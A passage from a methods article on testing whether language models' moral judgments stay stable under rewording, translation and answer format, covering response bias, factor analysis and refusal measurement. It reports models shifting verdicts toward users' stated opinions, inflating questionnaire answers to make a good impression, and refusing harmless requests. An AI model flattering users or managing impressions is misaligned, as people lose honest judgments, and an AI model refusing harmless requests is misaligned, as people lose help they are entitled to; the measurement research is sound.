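| Paraphrase | "It began to rain" becomes "rain started falling" | Emphasis, tone, the order of facts |
| Narrator | "My partner" becomes "the main person's partner" | Closeness, credibility, signs of intent |
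| Persuasive cue | The narrator adds that friends think she overreacted | Evidence about what happened |
| Answer format | The explanation comes before the verdict | The task and the range of possible answers |
| Translation | English becomes Korean | Politeness, family terms, the strength of moral words |

Averaging across these kinds makes a result hard to interpret, and even a single kind can be too broad. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) added persuasive lines to 240 first-person moral vignettes and measured how far verdicts moved compared with a matched control. GPT-5 mini's verdicts moved by 38 percentage points when the user stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently, but by only 5 when the user made a hedged challenge to its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts moved by 13 points in the first case and 22 in the second. A single "persuasion" score would hide that the two models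 are vulnerable to different persuasive lines.

### Translation

Translators have to make choices that the original leaves open. German has a formal and an informal "you", and Korean speakers normally specify whether a brother is older or younger. His relative age may be morally relevant in a dilemma about what someone owes a brother.

Back-translation became a standard check in cross-cultural psychology after Richard Brislin's work around 1970. One person translates the item into the target language, a second who has not seen the original translates it back, and the researchers compare the two texts in the original language. This catches omissions and obvious mistakes. But it can't detect a wrong choice between the German forms of "you" or the Korean words for "brother", because either choice comes back as the same English word. A stilted word-for-word translation can also come back perfectly,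 and a skilled back-translator may repair a bad translation without mentioning it. Using the same language model in both directions adds another risk, because it may make matching errors.

In committee translation, two or more translators write independent drafts and discuss them with a reviewer who knows the questionnaire. An adjudicator settles disagreements, and the team then pretests the result and documents its decisions. The European Social Survey uses this method. A committee is better at judging idiom and tone because its members discuss the target text directly. However, because they all know the source language, they may not notice when the translation sounds odd to someone who speaks only the target language. They can also share a dialect or defer to a senior colleague. Interviews in which monolingual speakers explain the question in their own words help with these problems.

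Neither procedure can show that two moral words are equally strong. A committee might reasonably translate "wrong" with a word closer to "improper" or one closer to "wicked". That choice would shift the item's intercept in the factor model, and researchers can detect the shift only by giving the item to respondents.

Researchers also need at least two independent translations per language to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translator's choices. If a model's answers to two French versions differ from each other as much as either set differs from its answers to the English, there is little reason to attribute the difference to French. The same check is useful in tests of refusals, where a mistranslated request may no longer be dangerous, and in value surveys, even those with established human translations.

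### Everyday disputes under rewording

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 disputes posted from January to March 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was at fault. They used Gemini to write eleven variants of each. Three were surface edits that removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Two changed the viewpoint, and six added a persuasive cue.

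Four models then chose among five verdicts: narrator at fault, other party at fault, everyone at fault, no one at fault, or too little information. This produced 129,156 judgments. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict across three runs of the original post.

| Model | Surface edits | Changed viewpoint | Persuasive cues | Three identical runs disagreed |
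|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All models | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The noise floor in the last column is not quite comparable with the flip rates for surface edits, because it counts any disagreement among three runs, while the flip rates come from single new answers. If each run has a 3% chance of departing from a model's usual verdict, three runs will disagree about 9% of the time, but a single new answer will depart from that verdict only 3% of the time. A comparable noise floor would therefore be lower, by up to a factor of three. So although the flip rates for surface edits seem to fall largely within the listed floor, the edits probably had a small real effect. For GPT-4.1, the flip rates exceed even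 the listed floor.

The viewpoint versions flipped far more verdicts than noise can explain, but the change of narrator is probably not the main reason. One of the two versions kept the first person of the original posts, removed references to Reddit and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. Both versions also used a different evaluation question and replaced forum abbreviations such as "YTA" with labels such as "At_Fault". The lost forum context, the new labels and the rewriting of the whole text could each have contributed. A cleaner design would keep the question and labels fixed and compare the third-person version with an equally thorough first-person rewrite.

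Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested the effect of answer format on 1,200 of the posts and variants. Their usual format asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. They also tried asking for the explanation first, moving the instructions to the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), and giving the dilemma with no instructions. Only 35.7% of cases received the same verdict under all three alternatives.

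That figure may partly reflect how the study measured and sampled verdicts. In the version without instructions, models wrote free-form advice, and another language model inferred the verdict. In a validation sample, the inferred verdicts matched those of two human annotators only 48% and 56% of the time, while the annotators matched each other 68% of the time. Across the three protocols that requested a verdict directly, verdicts matched in 59% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. The study also used equal numbers of disputes from each of four verdict categories, which gave extra weight to disputes where no one or everyone was at fault. Those verdicts flipped about half the time when the text changed, compared with 8.9% for disputes where the other party was at fault. Verdicts on everyday posts as a whole would probably be more stable, but the format clearly affects them.

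Extended reasoning made little difference. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share of matching verdicts from 67.8% to 69.2%. The share was 61.3% for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, compared with 58.6% for V3.

### Measuring the noise

A single noise floor for a whole dataset hides large differences between items. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models the same question 15 times about each of 200 posts. Posts with more varied answers also had verdicts that flipped more often under rewording, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.49 depending on the model. A tiny shift can flip a nearly even verdict, so researchers should report changes in the probability of each verdict alongside the number of flips.

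Newer models often answer more consistently when asked the same question again. Chandak and colleagues gave 12 models 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, and asked each question ten times. GPT-5.2 gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 80% of the dilemmas, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 92%. These figures don't transfer directly to the Reddit disputes, which had five possible verdicts. The models were just as consistent on cases that divided physicians, so high consistency doesn't mean that a question is easy.

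Companies can update the models they host, so repeats collected within an hour may understate how much answers differ between conditions collected weeks apart. Huang addressed this by resending 920 identical prompts days to weeks later. Mixing all the conditions together and collecting them over the same period is simpler.

### Why other studies find more stability

Studies of more recent models have found small or hard-to-detect paraphrase effects. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs, but with so few pairs, the true rate could be about 20 points lower.

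Chandak and colleagues ran a stronger test on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Paraphrasing changed fewer than 9% of decisions at every level of rewriting, compared with 3% when the same wording was repeated. The difference was not statistically significant. Decisions changed much more often when the researchers reversed the ethical content, such as by making a patient prefer the other treatment. This control is useful because a model that ignored the details of the case would also be stable under paraphrase. However, the significance test compared ranks, so it could have missed large shifts in a few dilemmas.

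Li and colleagues tested paraphrases on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and Jev 1.13, a system that returns a structured choice instead of text. Across the 262 paraphrases that passed screening, none of the four showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the person or animal first. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell by 3 points (95% interval −6.3 to +0.3), which rules out a large average effect. Jev 1.13's interval, −22 to +10 points, is too wide to rule one out.

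These findings are compatible with the flips on Reddit posts, partly because the studies measured different things. Li and colleagues compared average rates, and opposite changes cancel in an average. GLM 5.3 Flash put the person or animal first in 17% of its original answers and 19% of its answers to paraphrases, but up to 37% of its answers could have changed. The number of possible verdicts also affects the flip rate. Across all the text changes in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, 12.4% of verdicts flipped, but 42% of those flips didn't change whether the narrator was blamed. With only two possible verdicts, blamed and not blamed, the flip rate would have been about 7%.

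The items also differed in difficulty. Li and colleagues accepted a scene only if at least four of five reviewers agreed on which side faced the greater physical harm. Four other people then judged every prompt, and all chose the object every time. Many of the Reddit disputes had no such clear answer. Finally, Li and colleagues' rewordings kept the question and the order of the options, while the viewpoint versions changed the question, the labels and most of the text. Newer models may also be more stable, but these studies can't separate that from the differences in design.

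### When a changed verdict may be correct

The main objection to using flips as evidence of instability is that a new framing may carry morally relevant information. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept this for their persuasive cues, one of which has the narrator admit to having reacted this way before, which is evidence about the narrator's conduct. They also concede that retelling a story from another viewpoint can change how intentional an act or how close the people seem.

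It is sometimes hard to tell whether a rewording keeps the question the same. In one post, a man says he questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious, and asks whether he was wrong. When an edit replaced his question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of four models switched to blaming him. The edit does not change what he did, but his confidence might reasonably suggest that he was less considerate than he first appeared.

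Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, deliberately changed details known to affect human judgment. They started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. Different versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the reader's family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

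They also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of each dilemma. People were 8 points more willing to break the rule when the benefits were explicit, 11 points when the suffering was vivid and 12 points when the victims were family. So a shift in a model's verdict under these framings doesn't necessarily mean the verdict is unstable. But the study didn't include morally irrelevant rewordings for comparison, so we can't tell how much of each model's shift came from the new information and how much from the change of text.

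Sauter and Schirmer also check for borderline flips by calculating the share of dilemmas where a model's original probability of breaking the rule was within 10 percentage points of 50%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had few such dilemmas but still reversed many decisions, which suggests that the new context had a substantial effect.

A good first test of whether a rewording keeps the question the same is to check whether people change their answers too, but irrelevant framing can also sway people. A better test uses two groups. Each person in the first group sees only one version, as in Sauter and Schirmer's survey. Each person in the second group sees both versions side by side, with the difference marked, and says whether that difference should affect the verdict.

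| People who see one version | People who see both versions | Likely explanation of a model's shift |
|---|---|---|
| Change their verdict | Say the difference matters | The rewording changed the moral content |
| Change their verdict | Say it should not matter | A framing effect that people share |
| Keep their verdict | Say it should not matter | A wording effect specific to models |
| Keep their verdict | Say the difference matters | Unclear: the effect may be small or the sample too small |

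An invariance test should include only rewordings that people who see both versions consider irrelevant to the value judgment. Researchers can also ask readers factual questions about each version, such as whether the narrator meant to cause hurt. If the answers differ, the rewording changed what readers believe happened, even if nobody noticed a change in the text.

Measuring shifts on individual dilemmas requires a fairly large sample. With 132 people spread over four versions, about 33 saw each version of each dilemma. When opinion is evenly split, the standard error of the difference between two versions is then about 12 percentage points, as large as the average shifts. The averages over 20 dilemmas are much more precise, but a weak correlation between people's shifts and a model's shifts on individual dilemmas could be mostly noise. Detecting a 10-point shift on one dilemma requires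 nearly 400 people per version.

Human agreement also does not show which verdict is right. Many people are more willing to break a rule for their own family, and it is debatable whether a model that advises strangers should be too. The test can still show whether a rewording kept the question the same, which is all an invariance study uses it for.

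## Separating values from habits of answering

Rewording a question can change how a model uses the answer options, even if the moral content stays the same. A model may favour high numbers, the word "no" or the first option listed, regardless of the question. Psychologists call this response bias. Its best-known form in people is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement.

Researchers should check for response bias before they fit a factor model, because a factor model picks up anything that makes answers rise and fall together. If some language models tend to choose high numbers and others low ones, their ratings will correlate across items and produce a strong latent variable. This habit may also survive rewording, so the questionnaire could pass tests for every level of invariance even though its latent variable reflected only a tendency to choose high numbers.

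### Forward- and reverse-keyed items

Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates less. On an honesty scale, "It is wrong to mislead a friend" is forward-keyed and "White lies do no harm" is reverse-keyed. A model that values honesty should agree with the first statement and disagree with the second, whereas a model that favours high numbers will tend to rate both highly.

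Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use this contrast to separate trait from habit. For respondent *j* answering item *i*, their model is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_i(\theta_j - m) + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *k* is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item, *θ* is the trait, *b* is the respondent's bias towards high numbers and *ε* is noise. This factor model is simpler than the general one because every item has a loading of 1 or −1, but it adds the term *b* for the habit.

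When a respondent answers many items, the noise roughly averages out. The mean of the forward items is then *θ* + *b*, and the mean of the reverse items is 2*m* − *θ* + *b*. The bias raises both means, but the trait moves them in opposite directions. Solving for the two unknowns gives

$$\hat\theta_j = m + \frac{\bar F_j - \bar R_j}{2}, \qquad \hat b_j = \frac{\bar F_j + \bar R_j}{2} - m$$

where *F̄* and *R̄* are the raw forward and reverse means. Suppose a model's forward mean is 4.2 and its reverse mean is 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trait estimate is 3 + 0.4 = 3.4, and the bias estimate is 3.8 − 3 = 0.8. The table shows what three different rewordings would do to these estimates.

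| Effect of the rewording | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Both means rise by 0.4 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Forward mean rises and reverse mean falls by 0.4 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Only the forward mean rises by 0.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

If both means rise by 0.4, only the bias changes. A researcher who used only forward items would see the score rise from 4.2 to 4.6 and could easily conclude that the model had become more honest. The last row is harder to interpret because the formulas divide the change equally between trait and bias, but the rewording may only have made the forward items easier to agree with.

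The ends of the scale can also distort the estimates. A forward mean of 4.9 has almost no room to rise, so a stronger preference for high numbers will mainly raise the reverse mean. The trait estimate then falls even though the trait has not changed.

### Evidence from 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models and compared the results with answers from 20,993 people. Under their model, the covariance between the forward and reverse means across respondents is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. A negative correlation therefore means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in bias. The correlation *ρ* also gives the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias:

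$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

Across the five personality traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Bias therefore accounted for 9 to 16% of the variation between people and 81 to 90% of the variation between models.

Five models gave the same number to every item, but excluding those models still left correlations between +0.55 and +0.74. Trouble with negation could also have explained the correlations, since a model that overlooks the "not" in a reverse item will answer it like a forward one. But dropping the reverse items that contained negations barely changed them.

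These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that habit determines 81 to 90% of any single answer. The models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, and this low trait variation made the bias's share larger. The bias is still a serious problem for invariance tests, because loadings depend on differences between respondents, which here are the models.

Among the 46 open-weight models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias declined only weakly with model size. The correlation between the logarithm of size and the amount of bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. The ten proprietary models averaged about half as much bias as the open-weight models across personality and risk scales, and they matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness. Ten models are too few to show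 how the newest systems differ from one another, but the overall percentages probably overstate the problem for the newest systems.

### How bias makes a scale look reliable

Researchers often judge a scale by Cronbach's alpha, an index of reliability that rises with the number of items and the average correlation between them. Before computing it, they recode the reverse items so that a high score always indicates more of the trait. On a long scale where a share *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the average covariance between two recoded items is then approximately

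$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1-2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

The bias counts fully towards the scale's apparent reliability when every item is forward-keyed (*p* = 0) and cancels out when half the items are reverse-keyed.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in 29 personality and risk instruments, some of them behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. In models, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people. The models' alphas were 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, which researchers would normally consider good or excellent. On balanced scales, the average correlation between items was close to zero, and one task had an alpha of −0.52.

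All the scored items in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Portrait Values Questionnaire are forward-keyed, so a high alpha on either is weak evidence that models differ in moral concerns or values. However, Meyer and colleagues studied only personality and risk instruments, and found more bias on the risk ones. The bias could be larger or smaller on moral items. A direct test would give a balanced moral questionnaire to several dozen models and correlate their forward and reverse means.

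### Yes/no bias in moral judgments

*Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models often gave the same answer, usually "no", to yes/no questions that worded a moral choice in opposite ways, and people did not show this bias. According to 404 Media, the researchers suspect that companies introduce or amplify the bias when they fine-tune models to behave well.

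A model can tend to answer "no" whether or not it disagrees. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, comparing a neutral choice between two answers with several yes/no versions. In English, when asked whether they agreed, all five models chose "no" more often than they had chosen the equivalent answer in the neutral version. Four of the five also leaned towards "no" when asked whether they disagreed, so their apparent opinion reversed with the wording.

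Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish. With GPT-4o, switching from the neutral question to a yes/no question increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 70% in English and reduced them by 24% in German. The tasks differed between languages, so language may not be the cause. But if a habit of answering varies by language, a yes/no questionnaire could make a model appear to hold different values in English and German.

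Huang separated several of these habits in moral dilemmas. Let *p*₊ be the probability that a model favours an action when "yes" is the favourable answer, and *p*₋ the probability when "no" is. Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

estimate the model's stance on the action and its pull towards "yes", each on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" 20% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 90% of the time. Its stance is 0.1, slightly in favour of the action, and its pull is −0.7, strongly towards "no". Asked only whether it approved, the model would have seemed firmly against.

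Huang also reversed the printed order of "yes" and "no". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, the total pull was −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. Turning reasoning on brought the total 0.70 closer to zero. Reasoning did not help every model. At low effort settings, some models produced no reasoning on most calls.

Balancing the answer words and their order can still miss a bias. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no pull towards either "yes" or "no", but when Huang replaced those words with the letters A and B, it showed a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Huang found this pull when he reversed the question by changing one verb, from "approve" to "oppose". When he instead rewrote the whole question around the opposite course of action, the pull fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, and the confidence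 intervals included zero.

The choice of dilemmas also affects how much bias a test reveals, because a small bias changes a model's answer only when the model is nearly undecided. Huang found that GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off showed little bias even though it was nearly undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on only three, so its small average bias is weaker evidence. A test should therefore include some dilemmas on which the tested models are nearly undecided.

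Ratings were more consistent than yes/no answers. Huang had models rate each action and its alternative separately, then subtracted one rating from the other, which cancels a general preference for high numbers. Equivalent versions of the rating question typically gave results that differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' findings, because the ten models largely agreed on which actions were more acceptable, and a model can rank dilemmas consistently even if its differences from other models are mostly bias.

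### Social desirability

Reverse-keyed items don't remove social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A model with this tendency will agree that misleading a friend is wrong and disagree that white lies do no harm. Its mean score rises on forward-keyed items and falls on reverse-keyed items, as it would if the model had become more honest. A rewording that makes the question sound more like a test could therefore raise the trait estimate without changing the model's behaviour elsewhere.

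Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far the tendency to give socially desirable answers can move scores. Nine models played 50 personas with known personality profiles and answered the same questionnaire twice, once instructed to be honest and once instructed to make the best possible impression. With ordinary agreement ratings, scores shifted significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait.

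The researchers then grouped the same 60 statements into 30 pairs, matching statements about different traits that were nearly equally desirable, and asked which statement in each pair described the persona better. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The scores from these comparisons still recovered most of the personas' intended profiles, though somewhat less accurately than the ratings did. This may partly be because 30 comparisons give less information than 60 ratings.

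Paired statements could also help with moral questionnaires, for example by making a model choose between "keeps promises even when it requires sacrifice" and "helps strangers even when it requires sacrifice". But this would measure only which value the model ranks higher, so two models could make the same choices even if one gave both values much more weight. Desirability is also harder to separate from morality than from personality, since most people consider moral behaviour desirable.

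Plisiecki and colleagues found a component that explained nearly half the variation in models' questionnaire scores. Scores on a questionnaire designed to detect socially desirable responding had an absolute correlation of 0.91 with this component. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires had absolute correlations above 0.5 with it. The questionnaires included the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Schwartz's value survey. These results suggest that social desirability affects moral questionnaires as well.

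Plisiecki and colleagues tested whether the component partly reflects how readily models claim inner experience by also asking the models to answer as a typical human, which lets a model describe feelings without claiming to have them. They built a score from the items on which models disagreed more when answering neutrally than when imitating a human, and this score correlated with the component at 0.86. Human raters also judged the items' social desirability and inner-life content. Social desirability predicted an item's relationship to the component more strongly (standardized coefficient −0.41) than inner-life content did (0.23).

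The raters' six properties did not include keying, so ordinary response bias may also contribute. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a general preference for high numbers would push nearly all items in the same direction, but some items correlated negatively with the component. Researchers can check whether a moral scale measures this general tendency by adding a few non-moral items about feelings and self-presentation. If models' moral scores correlate as strongly with those items as with one another, the scale is probably not measuring a specifically moral concern. Human factor structures often fail to appear in models, so validating a questionnaire in people doesn't establish what it measures in models.

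### Refusals

Researchers can separate a general habit of refusing from sensitivity to danger by pairing dangerous requests with harmless ones that look similar. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, provides the formulas. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

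where *H* is the share of dangerous requests the model refuses, *FA* is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and the function *z* converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve. Discriminability, *d′*, measures how well refusals separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. The criterion, *c*, measures the general tendency to refuse, with lower values for models that refuse more.

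Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 20% of harmless ones, and after a rewording it refuses 97% and 40%. Discriminability is about 2.1 in both cases, while the criterion falls from −0.22 to −0.81, so the model has become more cautious without getting better at recognising danger. A benchmark with only dangerous requests would record this change as an improvement in safety.

Discriminability and the criterion are not perfectly separate in practice. In *Represented but misread* (2026), manipulations meant to change response bias mainly moved the criterion, but they also changed discriminability by 0.14 on average. The change in discriminability was statistically distinguishable from zero in 28 of 72 comparisons. The criterion depended on the prompt as well as the model, so researchers should compare models only on identical prompts.

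When requests vary in severity, plotting the refusal rate against severity is more informative than comparing two refusal rates. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) takes a similar approach to decisions about whether to act, plotting the rate of "yes" answers against the strength of the evidence. It estimates the curve's slope and the point where "yes" becomes the more common answer. For refusals, the slope would correspond to a loading, and the point where refusal becomes the more common response would correspond to a threshold.

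A change in the criterion still matters for safety because a general habit of refusing, though a poor measure of a model's values, affects which dangerous requests the model answers. Researchers should report both quantities for every condition.

### Controls for an invariance study

The right control depends on the type of item.

| Type of item | Control |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a statement | Equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items for each latent variable |
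| Rating of an action | Scale printed in both directions, and a separate rating of the alternative action |
| Yes/no verdict | "Approve" and "oppose" versions, with "yes" and "no" printed in both orders |
| Choice between two actions | Each action equally often in each position and under each label |
| Dangerous request | A harmless request with similar wording and length |

Even a large dataset can mislead if its answer options are unbalanced. Oh and Demberg re-examined a set of 50,000 self-driving car dilemmas in which "Case 1" spared pets about three times as often as humans in dilemmas between the two. A model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to prefer pets. After the researchers balanced the cases, some models' apparent preferences vanished, but others were real. When they swapped the two cases, under either of two sets of labels, Llama 3.1 70B changed its choice in only 4% of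 dilemmas between humans and pets, compared with 78% of those between fitter and less fit people. These models are old, but the same imbalance would mislead researchers testing any model that tends to choose one label.

Reversing the scale for every item does not solve the problem. If "strongly agree" moves from 5 to 1, a model that tends to pick high numbers will seem to disagree with everything rather than agree, and its answers will still look consistent. Meyer and colleagues found the same link between keying and reliability after such a reversal. They suggest reversing the scale for only half the items, which would avoid writing new statements, but they have not tested this. Huang's design for moral dilemmas is similar, since it collects ratings of each action in both directions.

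Reverse-keyed statements need careful writing. "Lying is not wrong" adds a negation that a model may overlook, and rejecting "Lying is harmless" is not quite the same as accepting "Lying is wrong". Researchers should treat a reverse-keyed statement as a separate item, with its own loading and intercept, and reword it for each condition as they do forward-keyed statements.

Some established questionnaires have no reverse items, and adding them would make the scores hard to compare with earlier studies. Researchers can instead subtract each respondent's average rating across the whole questionnaire from that respondent's scores, as Schwartz recommends for his value scales. This removes a uniform preference for high numbers, but also any real difference in how strongly models endorse the values overall, so the adjusted scores can show only each model's priorities among the values.

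Fully crossing two question directions, two printed orders and two sets of labels makes eight versions of every item. With 30 items, three wordings and two repeats, each model has to give 1,440 answers. A plan that needs fewer answers assigns different versions to different items so that each format appears equally often. The assignment must then stay the same in every condition, or a change of format will look like an effect of rewording.

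Free text avoids printed options. Huang asked models to state in their own words which of two actions they would take, and a separate model classified the answers. About 97.5% of the answers contained a clear decision, and two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of those that both scored. The resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had much less success inferring verdicts from free-form advice, probably because their models didn't have to choose between two stated actions. Neither free text nor training a model to give stable verdicts when options are reordered removes social desirability bias.

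Before fitting a factor model, researchers should compute the trait and bias estimates separately in each condition, and the correlation between forward and reverse means across models. If the correlation is positive, they can add the answering habit to the factor model as a second latent variable that raises every raw rating equally. They can then let the habit differ between conditions and test whether the moral trait's loadings and intercepts stay the same.

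## Testing whether the items group together in the same way

Researchers test configural invariance first, because comparing an item's loading or intercept across two wordings has no clear meaning if the items group differently in each.

### Setting up the test

Suppose a questionnaire has three dilemmas about harm and three about loyalty. The researcher first specifies that the harm dilemmas load only on a harm variable, the loyalty dilemmas load only on a loyalty variable, and the two variables may correlate. The researcher then fits this pattern to every condition at once. Each dilemma's loading on the other variable is fixed at zero in every condition, but the remaining loadings, the intercepts and the error variances can differ. A latent variable has no natural unit, so researchers usually set its variance to 1 in each condition.

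Data can contradict such a pattern because a latent variable restricts how items covary. If four items reflect one latent variable and have independent errors, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_3,x_4) = \mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_3)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,x_4)$$

since both sides equal the product of the four loadings and the squared variance of the latent variable. If the two products clearly differ, one latent variable can't explain the four items. Three items have only three covariances, which three loadings can nearly always reproduce, so testing a latent variable on its own takes at least four items.

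The number of restrictions is the model's degrees of freedom. In the six-item example, the items have 21 variances and covariances. The model estimates six loadings, six error variances and one correlation, which leaves 8 degrees of freedom. When the same language models answer two wordings, the researcher fits all 12 scores together, with correlations between all four latent variables and between the errors of each item's two versions. This larger model has 42 degrees of freedom.

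This method is called confirmatory factor analysis because the researcher states the pattern in advance. In exploratory factor analysis, every item may load on every latent variable, or factor, and the researcher looks for a sensible grouping afterwards. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis to benchmark results, with tasks as items and models as respondents, to separate the variation that tasks share from the variation specific to each task. Exploratory analysis is useful when nobody knows how items should group in language models, but researchers should then confirm the grouping on models they didn't use to find it.

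An exploratory analysis also needs a rule for how many factors to keep. Horn's parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. This comparison matters most in small samples. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) analysed 18 models' scores on agent-safety and capability tests. The first component explained 48.7% of the variance in raw scores but 40.8% when the researchers used ranks instead. With ranks, parallel analysis kept no factors, so the researchers did not infer a latent safety factor.

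### Reading the fit

The basic measure of misfit is chi-square, *χ*², which grows with the gap between the observed covariances and those the fitted model implies. If the pattern is right, *χ*² should be close to the degrees of freedom, *df*. Two common indices use the excess:

$$\mathrm{RMSEA}=\sqrt{\frac{\max(0,\;\chi^2-df)}{df\,(N-1)}}, \qquad \mathrm{CFI}=1-\frac{\max(0,\;\chi^2-df)}{\max(0,\;\chi^2_0-df_0)}$$

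- RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, is the excess misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for the number of respondents *N*. The usual cutoff is 0.06 or lower.
- CFI, the comparative fit index, compares the excess with that of a baseline model in which no items correlate (marked with a zero). The usual cutoff is 0.95 or higher.
- SRMR, the standardised root mean square residual, is the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies. The usual cutoff is 0.08 or lower.

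Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler proposed these cutoffs in 1999 after simulating questionnaires with 15 items and three factors. Nobody has established that they suit language models, and the indices can conflict. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* reports a configural model for simulated men and women whose CFI of 0.954 and SRMR of 0.021 indicate good fit, but whose RMSEA of 0.083 does not. The model's *χ*² was 1,114 on 520 degrees of freedom. That excess of 594 is large in absolute terms but small compared with the baseline model's, which must have been about 13,000 to give this CFI.

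Strongly correlated items tend to produce this combination because they leave little error variance. Even tiny residual correlations are then statistically detectable and raise *χ*² and RMSEA, while SRMR stays low. Simulated respondents are often too coherent, so researchers should expect to see this combination again. They should report all three indices and list the largest residual correlations to show which items the pattern does not explain.

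When answers are yes/no, the ordinary correlation between two items also depends on how often models refuse each one. Suppose 50% of models refuse request A, 90% refuse request B, and every model that refuses A also refuses B. The correlation is only 0.33, although both items fit a single ranking of the models perfectly. Requests with similar refusal rates therefore correlate more strongly than requests with different rates, and can form a factor that reflects only how often models refuse them. A paraphrase that changes refusal rates may then appear to change the grouping. Item response theory and tetrachoric correlations largely avoid this problem. Tetrachoric correlations estimate how strongly the continuous tendencies assumed to lie behind two yes/no answers are related.

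### Congruence, and how often it arises by chance

Tucker's congruence coefficient compares two sets of loadings directly. For one latent variable with loadings *x* in one condition and *y* in another,

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 \,\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Researchers usually take a congruence coefficient of 0.85 to 0.94 to mean that two factors are fairly similar, and 0.95 or more to mean that they are equal. But if four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in one condition and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in the other, the coefficient is 0.94, even though the strongest item has become the weakest. The coefficient is high because all the loadings are positive and moderately large.

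*Plausible but Not Valid* measured how much congruence arises by chance. Each of its 37 models role-played 100 Lithuanian employees, and the researchers compared the resulting three-factor solutions with those from 263 real employees. They then shuffled the item labels in each model's solution 500 times and recalculated the congruence.

| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models better than chance |
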